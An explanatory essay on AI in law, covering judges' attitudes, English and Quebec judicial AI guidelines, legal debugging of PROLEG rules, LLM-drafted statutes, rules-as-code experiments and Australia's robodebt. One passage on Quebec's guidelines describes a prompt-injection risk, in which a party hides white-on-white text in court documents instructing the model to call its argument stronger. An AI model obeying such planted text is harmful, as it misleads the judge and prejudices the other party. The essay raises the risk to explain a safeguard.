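The UK judges disagreed about sentencing. One thought that human involvement made sentencing worse for most minor offences, because each judge's preferences affected the sentence. Another struggled to see any role for AI in deciding whether to send someone to prison or take children into care, but could imagine a cheap tool settling a £500 dispute over a second-hand car. These views are compatible if the first judge had only fines in mind, but the first cares mostly about consistency and the second about what the person in court expects.

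They also disagreed about summaries. One wanted software to write the three-quarters of a judgment that covers the facts, the law and the arguments, leaving the judge to add the decision. Another had tried Microsoft's Copilot on a group of documents and wouldn't trust it to summarise anything unfamiliar.

Some senior judges are more optimistic. In a speech in May 2026, the Master of the Rolls, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, predicted that lawyers and judges would use AI in every aspect of their work. He also expected it to make justice faster and its cost more proportionate (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, 2026).

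The disagreement among American defenders was partly about experience. One wanted AI to lay out the pros and cons of different strategies. Another said, in effect, that years of representing clients had taught him more than ChatGPT knew, though he thought it might have helped him early in his career. The law professors in the study worried about those early years, when lawyers learn to interpret a client's awkward pause or respond quickly in court. If they are right, AI may help new lawyers most with the case they are working on but leave them less prepared for later cases.

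### England and Quebec draw the line differently

Two sets of rules from autumn 2026 show how courts act on these concerns. In October, Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which describes the approach as "cautious but positive". Quebec's courts had issued joint guidelines on generative AI in September, after a newspaper reported that a Quebec judgment had cited non-existent cases.

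The table compares them using Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026) and Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026).

| Task | England and Wales | Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding the outcome | Judge only | Judge only |
| Assessing evidence | AI may not displace the judge's assessment | Judges should not use AI to analyse facts or weigh evidence and credibility |
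| Writing reasons | AI may not displace the judge's reasoning, and the judge must approve any AI text | Judges should not use AI to draft any part of their reasons |
| Summarising | The courts have run pilots | Acceptable if the summary is purely descriptive |
| Building a chronology | The courts have run pilots | Seemingly acceptable if it only restates who said what, and in what order |
| Analysing documents | The courts have run pilots | Judges should not enter the parties' documents without appropriate verification |
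| Using confidential material | Only approved tools, with data kept in the UK and web access disabled | Judges should leave out anything that may be confidential |

The two agree on the core of judging and differ mostly on the work around it. Much of this difference comes from the available software. England has approved tools, but none of Quebec's four levels of court has deployed a secure one, so a Quebec judge who followed an English pilot's example might have to paste a confidential file into a commercial chatbot. With a secure tool, Quebec's courts could relax the rule on confidential material without changing their view of what judges are for. They would still be stricter than England's courts because of the advice against using AI to draft reasons.

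The Quebec rules are less strict in one respect, because the courts describe them as recommendations in Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026). English judges may use only approved tools, and the judge "remains fully accountable" for the output, according to the statement quoted in Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026).

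Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make law more accessible, accepts the limits Quebec's guidelines place on using AI to decide cases but thinks judges will find the rest of the guidelines unworkable. Judges shouldn't enter confidential information into an AI system, and almost everything related to their decisions is confidential, as the guidelines acknowledge. They also shouldn't enter their notes on an ongoing case. They shouldn't enter a party's documents without verifying them, because the documents might contain hidden instructions to the AI. For example, a party could add white text on a white page instructing the model to describe the party's argument as stronger. The guidelines don't explain what verification would be enough. Shniger concludes that judges can safely use AI for little more than correcting mechanical mistakes.

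He also objects to allowing only summaries that make no judgment about what matters, since AI is good at pointing out inconsistencies. No summary can fully meet that rule, because any text shorter than the original leaves things out, and choosing what to leave out involves some judgment about relevance. A summary of the robbery file might accurately report everything the cashier said about the knife and omit her remark that the light was poor. A judge can check each sentence against the source and still miss the omission. The same difficulty arises in England, where a judge who approves a summary without reading the file may have let the software select the evidence.

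The separate guidance for judges in England and Wales has warned against using AI for legal research or analysis, according to *AI and the Judiciary*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. But in the American survey described earlier, legal research was the most common use of AI among federal judges.

### Are practitioners protecting themselves?

Some developers think practitioners object because they have something to lose. One provider told Thiess that AI could replace lawyers and judges and that "they don't want to admit it", but also thought legal experts would remain necessary because so much of the profession depends on trust. A user of one of the tools said that colleagues who knew little about AI instinctively looked for what it couldn't do. Money may also matter, since another user said that law firms limit the time their lawyers spend helping to introduce a tool because they want to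 bill clients for that time.

The UK judges' answers partly fit this suspicion. Supreme Court judges were protective of writing and a trial judge of fact-finding, and they were more willing to hand over other work. They suggested that AI could settle small claims, which 11 of the 12 don't normally hear because they sat in the High Court or above. But judges may also guard the tasks they know best because they know how those tasks go wrong.

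Pay is unlikely to explain the public defenders' views. Those on a salary don't earn more by working slowly, and nearly all the participants wanted AI to take over hours of evidence review. They still wanted to keep client conversations and strategy for themselves, and professional pride may be part of the reason. But a lawyer's argument may be right even if the lawyer has a selfish reason for making it.

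A better reply from developers is that many practitioners misjudge what the tools can do. Martinho neither defined AI for the Portuguese judges nor measured how much they knew about it, and they answered in early 2023. The survey also reached 54% of the country's Supreme Court judges but only 12% of those in the lower courts. Several of the UK judges had tried the tools on cases they knew well, which is a sensible test. In one attempt, the chatbot found the right case but reported the opposite of what the court had decided. That happened by early 2025 at the latest, though, and models have improved a great deal since. Such failures are a good reason to test today's tools before deciding whether to reject them.

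Some of the judges' mistakes favored AI. One judge thought it could reduce confirmation bias because it doesn't know what answer the judge expects. But a judge who types "find cases showing that a folded knife is a dangerous weapon" has revealed the expected answer. Another assumed that an AI court would make panels of five judges pointless, since software would follow a single line of reasoning. A generative tool can give five different answers to the same question, although random variation is a poor substitute for deliberation among five people.

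Better software wouldn't resolve every objection. One judge imagined society deciding, as a matter of principle, that only a person should take children away from their family, even if AI would do it better. But the focus groups recognised that public attitudes might change after 15 years of AI decisions elsewhere. Martinho cites research in which court users, too, trusted human judges more than algorithms, especially in emotionally complex cases.

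Several of the UK judges wanted an experiment to address disputes about results. One imagined giving AI assistance to a random half of judges and comparing how often each group's decisions went to appeal. Another objected that it would take 500 years to collect enough data. Appeals would also be an unreliable measure, because people may appeal less when they can't afford it and more when they learn that a judge used AI. Solovey and colleagues suggest also measuring how many cases judges get through, how often higher courts reverse them, and whether the people in those cases thought the process was fair.

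## Finding faulty legal rules by debugging

A rule-based program won't flag an absurd result as a judge would, so researchers at Japan's National Institute of Informatics have developed a way for a judge to trace the cause with the program's help. They call the method legal debugging, after the way programmers search for the faulty line in a program.

### How a statute can be faulty

A close reader can find some faults in legal rules. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) gives two American examples. In 1995, Utah's supreme court found a provision "entirely inoperable" because its commands contradicted each other. In 2001, the US Supreme Court considered a gaming statute that mentioned tax reporting but cited a tax code chapter on wagering taxes.

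Other faults appear only when a case arises that the drafters didn't foresee. Under Article 612 of the Japanese Civil Code, a tenant may not sublet without the landlord's consent. If the tenant lets a third party use the property anyway, the landlord may cancel the lease. The text is consistent, but read literally, it allows the landlord to cancel the lease if a tenant goes away for a while and lets his son use the room.

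Japanese courts don't accept that result. Under a Supreme Court ruling of 25 September 1953, quoted in a poster by Satoh, a landlord can't cancel the lease over an unapproved sublet if special circumstances show that the tenant did not betray the landlord's trust.

Programmers would call such a rule faulty, but many lawyers would say that no drafter can list every exception and that courts are supposed to supply the missing ones. A program that contains only the words of Article 612 will still give the wrong answer in the son's case, and someone has to work out which rule to change.

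### How PROLEG handles exceptions and unproved facts

The researchers write the law in PROLEG, the language behind Satoh's collection of 2,500 rules. PROLEG keeps general rules and exceptions apart:

```
conclusion <= condition 1, condition 2, ...
exception(conclusion, exceptional circumstance)
```

The conclusion holds if every condition holds and no exception does. In Prolog, the older language on which PROLEG is based, the programmer writes each exception into the rule as a negative condition ("and not ..."). Satoh shows that anything written in one form can be translated into the other. But when a change in the law creates a new exception to a conclusion that three rules lead to, a Prolog programmer has to add it to all three, while a PROLEG programmer adds one line.

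PROLEG also follows a theory that Japanese lawyers use to decide who must prove what. Nguyen and Satoh (2024) explain in *KRAG Framework for Enhancing LLMs in the Legal Domain* that each side has to prove certain facts, and that a claim counts as false if the side responsible for proving it fails to do so. Suppose the tenant insists that the landlord agreed to the sublet by phone, the landlord denies it, and neither has a recording. The program treats the landlord as not having consented, because the tenant had to prove the call. The call may have happened, but the court has to decide the case either way.

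To apply this theory, PROLEG records whether a party alleged a fact, whether anyone offered evidence for it, whether the judge found it plausible, and whether the other side admitted it. The judge still weighs the evidence, although other researchers have also tried using logic programs for that task.

So when a programmer enters a fact as a condition or as an exception, this also settles who loses if nobody can prove it.

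### The sublet case, step by step

Wachara Fungwacharakorn, Satoh and three colleagues give a worked example in the *Proceedings of the 18th International Workshop on Juris-Informatics* (JURISIN, 2024). A landlord leases a room to a tenant and hands it over. The tenant goes home for a while and sublets the room to his son without the landlord's approval. The son moves in, and when the landlord finds out, he cancels the lease. The researchers say they simplified a real case. They must have changed it a lot, because the title of the judgment they cite concerns removing a building and surrendering land.

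In plain words, the coded rules are:

```
the landlord's cancellation is valid
   if the lease is effective
   and the sublease is effective
   and the third party is using the property
   and the landlord has declared the cancellation
   exception: the landlord approved the sublease

the lease is effective
   if landlord and tenant agreed on it
   and the landlord handed over the property

the sublease is effective
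   if tenant and subtenant agreed on it
   and the tenant handed over the property

the landlord approved the sublease
   if the approval came before the cancellation
```

First, the program derives the literal result. Both contracts are effective, the son is using the room, the landlord has declared the cancellation, and nobody has proved approval, so the cancellation is valid. The judge marks this conclusion as unintended.

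Next, the program goes through the intermediate conclusions that led to this result, and the judge says whether each one is as it should be. The program skips the plain facts, such as the handover of the room, because the court has already settled them. *Legal Debugging in Propositional Legal Representation* (Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2019) sets out what follows from each answer.

| Question for the judge | Answer in this case | Culprit if the judge had answered differently |
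|---|---|---|
| Should the lease count as effective? | Yes | The rule on effective leases |
| Should the sublease count as effective? | Yes | The rule on effective subleases |
| Should the landlord count as having approved? | No | The rule on approval |

The judge accepts every step that led to the cancellation but rejects the cancellation itself, so the cancellation rule must be incomplete.

A different judge might think that lending a room to a son isn't subletting. The culprit would then be the rule on effective subleases, and repairing it could affect every other rule that mentions a sublease. The culprit can therefore depend on how the judge interprets the law, even when the facts and code are the same.

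Finally, someone has to repair the rule. The usual repair is a new exception based on a fact that the old rules ignored. Satoh's poster shows the cancellation rule with the courts' exception added:

```
   exception: the landlord approved the sublease
   exception: circumstances show no breach of trust
              (unless other circumstances outweigh them)
```

With this exception, and a finding that temporarily lending the room to a son was not a breach of trust, the program concludes that the landlord can't cancel.

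A person has to make that finding. *Understanding "Juris-Informatics"* (2022), from the institute's magazine, NII Today, gives another version of the example, in which a tenant sublets to his sister. The diagram of the program's reasoning has a box for "only subletting to sister", marked as accepted, from which the program correctly concludes that the landlord can't end the lease. But the program has no rule for deciding that subletting to a sister leaves trust intact. "Breach of trust" is as open-textured as "dangerous weapon", so a judge has to settle the hardest question in the case, whether trust was breached, before the repaired rule can give the right result.

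The repair also affects who has to prove what. In the researchers' English version of the court's reasoning, the landlord can't cancel "unless they prove the lessee's destructing of confidence". But in the poster's code, the absence of a breach is an exception that helps the tenant, so the tenant has to prove it. If there is no evidence about trust, the landlord loses under the first version and wins under the second. The debugger would have found the same culprit under either version.

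### Why the search always finds a culprit

The method adapts algorithmic debugging, which Ehud Shapiro developed for ordinary programs in the early 1980s. Let M be the set of conclusions that the program derives from the literal rules, and let I be the set that the judge intends. A conclusion is unexpected if it belongs to one set but not the other. A conclusion p is a culprit in either of two situations:

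- p is not in I, but some rule produces p even when all the other conclusions are as the judge intends.
- p is in I, but no rule produces it from the other conclusions that the judge intends.

The cancellation is a culprit of the first kind. If an unexpected conclusion is not a culprit, something it depends on must also be unexpected, so the search moves there. Fungwacharakorn and Satoh prove that the search always ends at a culprit, provided the rules are not circular (for example, making a lease effective only if the sublease is, and the sublease only if the lease is).

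The benefit should be greater in a large body of rules than in a single article, where three questions hardly require a computer. Suppose that each conclusion depends on four others, for five levels. More than 1,300 conclusions then lie below the first one, but the judge has to answer at most 20 questions, four at each level, because an unexpected conclusion shows which branch to follow. A judge searching by hand might stop at the first rule that looks suspicious.

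The search finds one faulty rule at a time. After each repair, the judge has to check the new results and search again if any are still wrong.

The proof also depends on what counts as a settled fact. In the sublet example, the use of the room by a "third party" is a fact, so the judge can't say that a tenant's own son shouldn't count as a third party. In the simplified armed robbery rule from earlier, "carries a dangerous weapon" would be a fact too. If a judge thought that a folded knife wasn't a dangerous weapon, the debugger would identify the definition of armed robbery as the faulty rule. To avoid this, the programmer would have to foresee that the phrase will cause problems and write a separate rule for what counts as a dangerous weapon.

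### Changing as little as possible

Minimal revision means repairing the unexpected result while changing as little else as possible. The change can be measured by how much of the text differs or by how many situations now have a different outcome.

The two measures can conflict. *Fundamental Revisions on Constraint Hierarchies for Ethical Norms* (Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and Satoh, 2022) illustrates this with two moral norms, "protect others" and "don't lie". The first has priority, so you should lie if that is the only way to protect someone. Then you realise that this includes lying to protect a criminal. Swapping the priorities is a small edit, but it also forbids lying to protect an innocent person. Rewriting the first norm to exclude lies that protect criminals takes three edits, but it changes only the outcome you objected to.

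In the sublet case, deleting the cancellation rule would be simple, but landlords could then never cancel under Article 612 over an unapproved sublet. An exception for "a son using the room while the tenant is away" would change very few outcomes. The courts' exception for cases where trust remains intact changes more outcomes, because it can also cover the sister. The repair that changes the fewest outcomes may therefore be narrower than the principle a court wants. Repairs built from the extra facts of one case tend to be too specific, and a later version of legal debugging adds steps that use existing legal concepts to generalise them.

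A repair also shouldn't spoil cases that the old rule got right. *On the Legal Revision in PROLEG program* (Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and Satoh, 2020) proposes an algorithm that traces which cases the lawmakers meant each rule to cover, then revises the rules to handle both those cases and the new one. *Effects of Legal Revision in PROLEG* (Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and Satoh, 2021) uses the same tracing to remind the user to check for side effects. This reminder is probably the most useful part for a legislature. A drafter who adds an exception for family members could see that it also protects a tenant who sublets to an estranged brother at a profit, if the rules or stored cases include those facts.

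### Asking a language model for repairs

Traditional legal debugging is better at finding the faulty rule than at suggesting how to fix it. In the 2024 JURISIN paper, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues therefore tried language models. They first gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the facts and rules and asked them why the cancellation might not be valid. Among other reasons, GPT-3.5 suggested that the landlord might have approved the sublet or not known about it, although the facts ruled out both.

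They then ran the debugger before consulting GPT-4 and gave the model the judge's answers along with the facts. The most common suggestion, made in five trials, was that the law didn't support cancellation in such situations, which doesn't help anyone write an exception. In four trials, the model suggested that the landlord hadn't taken legal action to enforce the cancellation, which the researchers thought conflicted with the facts. In two, it suggested that the son's use of the room "did not materially affect the lease agreement". This is close to the courts' idea of intact trust, though a use that does no material harm could still break the trust of a landlord who had expressly forbidden it.

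With one case and five trials, the test is only a demonstration, and it used GPT-4, which is now an old model. Repeating it on the same case with a current model would prove little, because the exception has been part of Japanese law since 1953 and the model may reproduce it from its training data. A better test would use cases in which a court created an exception after the model's training ended.

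### Finding trouble before a case arises

Legal debugging begins when somebody objects to a result. Other methods look for problems in the text or code beforehand.

In *Law Smells*, Coupette, Hartung and colleagues (2021) borrow the software engineering concept of a "code smell", a surface feature that often points to a deeper problem. They wrote programs to detect five such features in statutes and tried them on the United States Code, the collection of federal statutes.

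| Law smell | What the software looks for | Why it can cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated phrase | The same long wording in many places | An amendment may change some copies and miss others |
| Long element | A section with an unusually large amount of text | Readers struggle to find the relevant part |
| Ambiguous syntax | "And", "or" or punctuation that allows two readings | People go to court over the meaning |
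| Large reference tree | A section that makes sense only after following many cross-references | A change in one place can have unintended effects elsewhere |
| Natural language obsession | Data, such as committee names, written as ordinary prose in varying formats | The data are hard to extract and update |

Ambiguous syntax can be expensive. In 2017, an American appeals court began an opinion about overtime pay with "For want of a comma, we have this case". But Coupette and colleagues stress that a smell usually, but not always, indicates a problem. A section may be long because its subject is complicated. Article 612, by contrast, would probably pass all five tests, because nothing is wrong with its drafting.

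A second approach is to generate test cases, and *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that does this for laws written in Catala, the language that keeps code next to the statute. Officials in public administrations already write such tests by hand, working out the right result from the statute and comparing it with the program's. An automatic tool can try combinations of facts that nobody thought of, and it gives lawyers a concrete case to check against the text. However, it can only vary the facts that the code mentions. It could test every date of the landlord's approval without ever varying whether trust survived, because the literal version of Article 612 has no input for it.

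A third approach is to look for inconsistencies between rules. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes a test on section 121 of the American tax code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. The researchers coded the section in Prolog and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to look for inconsistencies in the code. They analysed two of the four it proposed. Both scored zero for accuracy, though one sounded plausible, and the researchers concluded that language models are unreliable when used alone for such reasoning. A program can run the Prolog rules and compare their results without relying on the model's judgment.

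### Can language models write the rules?

All of these methods except law smells need someone to translate the statute into code first. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) addresses this bottleneck and describes a test on Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Article 6 lists the grounds on which an organisation may lawfully process personal data.

The researchers used a customised version of ChatGPT-5 with one fixed set of instructions. The model had to find related articles and recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), combine them into a detailed rule, restate that rule in if-then form, and write it as a Prolog program. The researchers chose Prolog because models are more proficient in it, then converted the result to PROLEG. Legal experts reviewed the if-then rules, and PROLEG specialists reviewed the code.

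The finished program could handle a simple case in which a bank collected customers' data with their consent and used them for marketing. One customer withdrew consent, but the bank wanted to keep using that customer's data. The program concluded that this would be unlawful and showed the steps behind that conclusion.

The experts found several kinds of error in the model's drafts:

- **Missing conditions.** The rule on consent required that people give it freely and be able to withdraw it, but left out the requirement that the request be in clear language and distinguishable from other matters.
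- **A factor turned into a fixed rule.** The regulation treats it as one consideration among others if a company makes a service depend on consent that the service doesn't need. In the model's version, such consent was never freely given.
- **Invented wording.** A rule about foreign legal obligations contained the phrase "without an EU legal mandate", which is not in the relevant text.
- **Narrower terms.** The model limited "vital interest" to interests essential for life or physical integrity, while the experts thought that it could also cover private property.

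The model's answer on the last point is defensible, because one of the GDPR's recitals refers to interests "essential for the life" of a person. Human coders also disagree about what a statute means, so an expert's correction doesn't always mean the model was wrong.

Turning a factor into a fixed rule is a more serious error because the code still runs, so a lawyer who checked only whether the program worked would miss it. The model also found slightly different sets of related provisions when the researchers repeated the same instructions.

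The test shows that a model can produce a useful first draft of PROLEG rules. It doesn't show how much time this saves, since the researchers reported no error rate and didn't compare the model with a lawyer coding the article from scratch. They also tested only one article and one model.

Translating the facts of a case is a separate problem. *Identifying Semantic Gaps between Legal Case Descriptions and Logical Fact Formulas* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh, July 2026) describes a small test in which four models compared descriptions of traffic cases with coded rules. One task was to find details that the code left out but that might matter later, such as the vehicle being a tractor or the junction being outside a town. New exceptions often come from such details, as with the tenant's son. The models found between 73% and 100% of them, but there were only ten to find, in six cases, and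 no legal expert had checked the answer key.

### What the judge still has to decide

Legal debugging assumes the judge's answers are correct. If a judge dislikes Article 612 and marks every cancellation as unintended, the debugger will identify a rule as faulty just as efficiently as it did in the son's case. It can show the judge what those answers imply, which may reveal that two of them conflict, but it can't show that the intended result is fair.

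The debugger also can't show that a court is allowed to make the repair. A Japanese court can read an exception for intact trust into the Civil Code, but a criminal court generally can't convict someone of an offence that no statute defines, however outrageous the acquittal seems. If the judge marks that acquittal as unintended, the debugger will still report a missing rule, the second kind of culprit defined above. The right response might then be a recommendation to the legislature.

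The debugger also doesn't show whether the error is in the law or in its translation into code. If the programmer had forgotten to enter the landlord's approval as an exception, a tenant with written permission would have lost, and the debugger would have flagged the cancellation rule even though the statute itself was fine. The judge therefore needs to compare the flagged rule with the official text before changing anything.

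No court is known to have used legal debugging in a live case. In 2022, NII Today described the use of PROLEG itself as "essentially limited to research and testing", mainly because lawyers had to enter the facts as code. Menus and language models could make entering facts easier, but someone still has to revise the rules when a new exception appears. Nguyen and Satoh describe this as slow work that requires great legal expertise. Satoh told the magazine that users want AI to work like a vending machine, with case details going in and a judgment coming out. Legal debugging, however, works only if a judge is willing to answer questions.

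## Who interprets the law when it becomes code

Legal debugging can start only after somebody has put a statute, or a version of it, into a form that a computer can execute. This is often called "rules as code". Many supporters see it as technical work, at least where the law consists of clear rules. If they are right, two competent people who code the same section should produce programs that give the same answers.

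### Three people code the same copyright rules

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment from late 2020 in which three legally trained research assistants coded the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week they coded the exceptions that let people use copyrighted works for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. Each had up to seven and a half hours and couldn't talk to the others. They used a language called Turnip, in which a coder mostly defines terms that can be true or false and combines them into if-then rules.

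The researchers compared the coders' lists of terms in pairs:

similarity = number of terms both coders used ÷ average length of their two lists

The average for the three pairs was 4.27%. One pair had about six terms in common, another had one, and the third had none.

In the second week, the coders met for two hours and agreed on a list of key terms. They then worked separately on other sections about what copyright covers and what infringes it. This time the average was 57.64%.

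These figures overstate the coders' initial disagreement. The comparison matched terms by name, so two coders who used different tenses for the same idea counted as disagreeing. The researchers later cleaned up the names and some badly formed rules, then reran the comparison.

| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
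| Whole rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Whole rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The rise between the weeks is also hard to interpret. With only three coders, one person's habits can change the average a lot. The second week's sections may have been easier to code alike, and no comparison group coded them without the meeting. Some of the rise was almost guaranteed because all three coders used the same list of terms.

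Even after tidying, most of the rules in the second week differed, though some of the differences were harmless. For example, one section gives the owners of certain works a rental right but excludes computer programs. One coder wrote a single rule with the condition "not a computer program", while another wrote a general rule and an exception, and both versions give the same answer. Running all three programs on the same hundred disputes and counting how often the outcomes differ would measure disagreement better.

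Other differences could matter in a real case. The act lists five matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider when deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations, but the third entered them as ordinary facts, so that program wouldn't treat them as matters the decision-maker must consider. Only one coder's published rules for this provision include how much of the work the person copied, which would matter to a student who photocopied a whole book. The other coders may have dealt with this factor elsewhere.

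One coder also treated "research or study" as a single term, while another split it into several. An Australian court had considered research and study separately in 1990, so the second version fits the case law better. If the coders had met beforehand and agreed on the single term, their similarity score would have gone up, because it measures only agreement between coders, but their code would have been further from the case law.

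Witt and colleagues therefore want a separate legal check, in which the coder reads the provision in the context of the whole act, considers its purpose and any court decisions, and then tests the code on cases. In the experiment, the coders also put an asterisk beside terms that a person would have to interpret. But a coder who is still unsure can't ask an Australian court which reading is right, because courts there rule only on actual disputes about somebody's rights or duties.

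### Fifteen teams code a bankruptcy rule

The copyright coders at least had legal training, but many teams that build legal software consist only of engineers. A common proposal is to add a lawyer, which *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested with 15 teams. Nine consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to complete a warm-up exercise and then turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a web page that asks users about their debts and advises them.

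Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but the excerpt lists three kinds that it normally leaves in place: debts from fraud and similar wrongdoing, child support and alimony, and some student debts. It can still cancel those student debts if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". The researchers chose this text because it is vague about what counts as undue hardship but clear that each debt needs its own answer. For example, somebody who owes both child support and a student loan will still owe the child support, but may get rid of the loan.

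Thirteen of the 15 tools got the clear part wrong. Some showed no more questions once a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had a student loan never learned that it might be cancelled. Others let people escape debts from fraud by enrolling as students. One computer scientist noted that this "doesn't seem right" but thought it matched the statute.

Eight of the nine teams without a law student made such errors, as did five of the six with one. Legal help didn't prevent these errors, and too few teams avoided them, one in each group, to tell whether it reduced them.

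In the mixed teams, mistakes about the law usually arose in communication between the two partners. Several law students explained the law correctly, then wrote an outline or drew a flowchart for the computer scientist to follow. One outline didn't say whether the program should stop or continue after a "yes". In another team, the law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The computer scientist replied that any problem must be in the outline, and the team left the tool unchanged. In three of the six mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

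Legal help made more difference to the vague part. Most American courts find undue hardship only if debtors can't maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, are likely to stay in that position, and have made good-faith efforts to repay. Courts in two federal circuits use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances.

None of the teams without a law student used either test, although three had come across the stricter one online. Six asked users whether repayment would cause undue hardship. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns employers. One left out the exception, so its tool told everyone with student debt that bankruptcy couldn't help them.

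All six law students saw that the phrase needed interpreting. But five of their teams made the test stricter than it is in court, because they thought a computer needed sharp boundaries. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who earned more than that. The sixth team used its tool to tell people with student debt to see a lawyer.

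The law students' version may do more harm than the vague question, because a user who reads that their income is too high may give up on a claim that a judge would have accepted. Someone who doesn't understand "undue hardship" may look for help instead.

The participants were also too confident. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks without legal training use their tool to decide cases. None of the six law students agreed to that, but four would have put their tool on a public advice website.

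A few hours of work by students resembles a volunteer project or a hackathon more than work at an established software company. The sessions were also in 2021, before language models became good at coding. A current model would probably distinguish the three kinds of debt. It would still have to choose a test for undue hardship and how strictly to apply it, and a programmer with no legal training might not notice those choices.

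### Robodebt

Australia's robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government applies a wrong reading of the law to everyone at once. Welfare recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments depended on those earnings. The system compared their reports with tax records, which gave totals for much longer periods. It spread each total evenly over the fortnights and treated a shortfall in the reported earnings as a sign of overpayment.

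Suppose a student earns $13,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no earnings for those months. The system divides $13,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $500 in every fortnight of the year, so she appears to owe money.

The scheme was unlawful because the amount of benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, and an average can't prove that. It also left people to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. People who hadn't kept their payslips lost, just as the choice between a condition and an exception in the sublet example settled who lost when there was no evidence.

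According to Witt and colleagues, the government raised hundreds of thousands of wrong debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. The judge, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme a "massive failure in public administration".

Witt and colleagues say the legal errors got into the system inadvertently. Escher and colleagues cite research that attributes the errors more to policy. According to that research, the designers wanted to be "tough on welfare" and save money, and they chose an efficient design over standards that lawyers and officials had proposed. If so, adding another lawyer to the team might have made little difference.

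The averaging was simple arithmetic. A tester who compared the program with its specification might have found no errors, because the government had specified the wrong calculation.

### The objection that code fixes the meaning too early

Robodebt was an obvious misreading, but some legal scholars think that coding a statute can be harmful even if the reading is reasonable. McBride and Diver (2024), in *Research Study on Computational Law*, examine what such technology does to the protection that law gives people. Diver's chapter, *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, contains an argument that runs roughly as follows:

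1. The words of a statute get their full meaning only when somebody applies them to a case. Legislators can't foresee every case, so they leave disputes about meaning to the courts.
2. A program needs a definite instruction, so whoever writes it has to choose one reading in advance.
3. The program applies that reading immediately. There is no pause in which an official or the person affected could question it.
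4. The coder, who probably works for the government, therefore settles what the law means before anyone can argue for a different reading. A court may see the question much later or never.

Diver concludes that coded rules should never have legal force of their own.

The first premise is convincing for phrases such as "undue hardship" and "dangerous weapon". It matters less for a rule that sets the age for a benefit at 67, although someone could still dispute a birth certificate.

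The second premise is too strong, because a program can leave a question open. The British nationality program left the user to judge "good character", and the copyright coders used asterisks to leave questions open. Diver answers that the coder still decides which questions to leave open. A coder who treats "third party" as a plain fact, as in the sublet example, won't think of adding a question about family members.

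Whether the third premise holds depends on what the program is for. Diver himself sees little danger in software that labels the sections of an act, and he thinks logic checks can help drafters find mistakes before a bill passes. He worries more when a program advises the public or enforces a rule automatically, as robodebt largely did. JusticeBot, the Quebec housing tool, is less of a problem because it leaves the landlord to judge whether a tenant was late "frequently". A judge using decision support also has time to question the program's reading, though automation bias may keep the judge from doing so.

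Diver's best example of the harm is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit that people claim online. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, found that the system departed from the legislation in places and was too inflexible for staff to correct unfair results, for example by letting somebody submit a claim earlier than usual. The charity thought that better design could have avoided some of these problems, so those are not an inevitable result of using code.

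He also worries that governments will start to favour policies that are easy to code. Denmark already aims to write its laws with simple rules and clear terms where possible, so that public bodies can automate more cases. This could lead to fewer laws that leave room for individual circumstances. But simple rules also help people. A tenant is better off knowing that seven late payments are too many than having to guess what "frequently" means.

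### Forms and handbooks fix a reading too

One reply to Diver is that government offices were deciding in advance what laws meant long before they had computers. A paper form with a single box for "annual income" can cause the same problem as robodebt. Thousands of clerks can treat a vague phrase the same way because they follow a handbook that most applicants will never see.

Software projects also often involve a document of this kind. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko report in *Catala* (2021) that lawyers in French agencies first write a detailed description of what the program should do, including how to interpret the statute. Programmers then write the code from that description, often without looking at the statute. The description is often ambiguous, and programmers spend hours on the phone asking the lawyers what they meant. The bankruptcy teams had similar trouble with their outlines.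 Because the lawyers make many of the important choices before coding starts, banning the code would leave those choices in place.

But a clerk who sees that the handbook gives an absurd result can sometimes ignore it or ask a supervisor. Diver calls attention to this everyday discretion, which a program removes unless its designers deliberately keep it. Discretion can also lead to unequal treatment. The Miami asylum judges had plenty of it, and an applicant's chances depended heavily on which of them heard the case.

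Another reply is that code at least records somebody's chosen reading of the law, which makes that reading much easier to find and challenge than an unwritten habit in a benefits office. If the government had published robodebt's averaging rule with a worked example, a welfare lawyer could have spotted the flaw in minutes.

This works only if people can see the code. *Rules, Computation and Politics* describes an investigation of how France calculates housing benefits. The researchers couldn't get the official program, so they rebuilt the calculation and met the officials who write the housing rules. They found three types of small programming choices that had gone unnoticed and that an applicant couldn't have discovered by reading the law.

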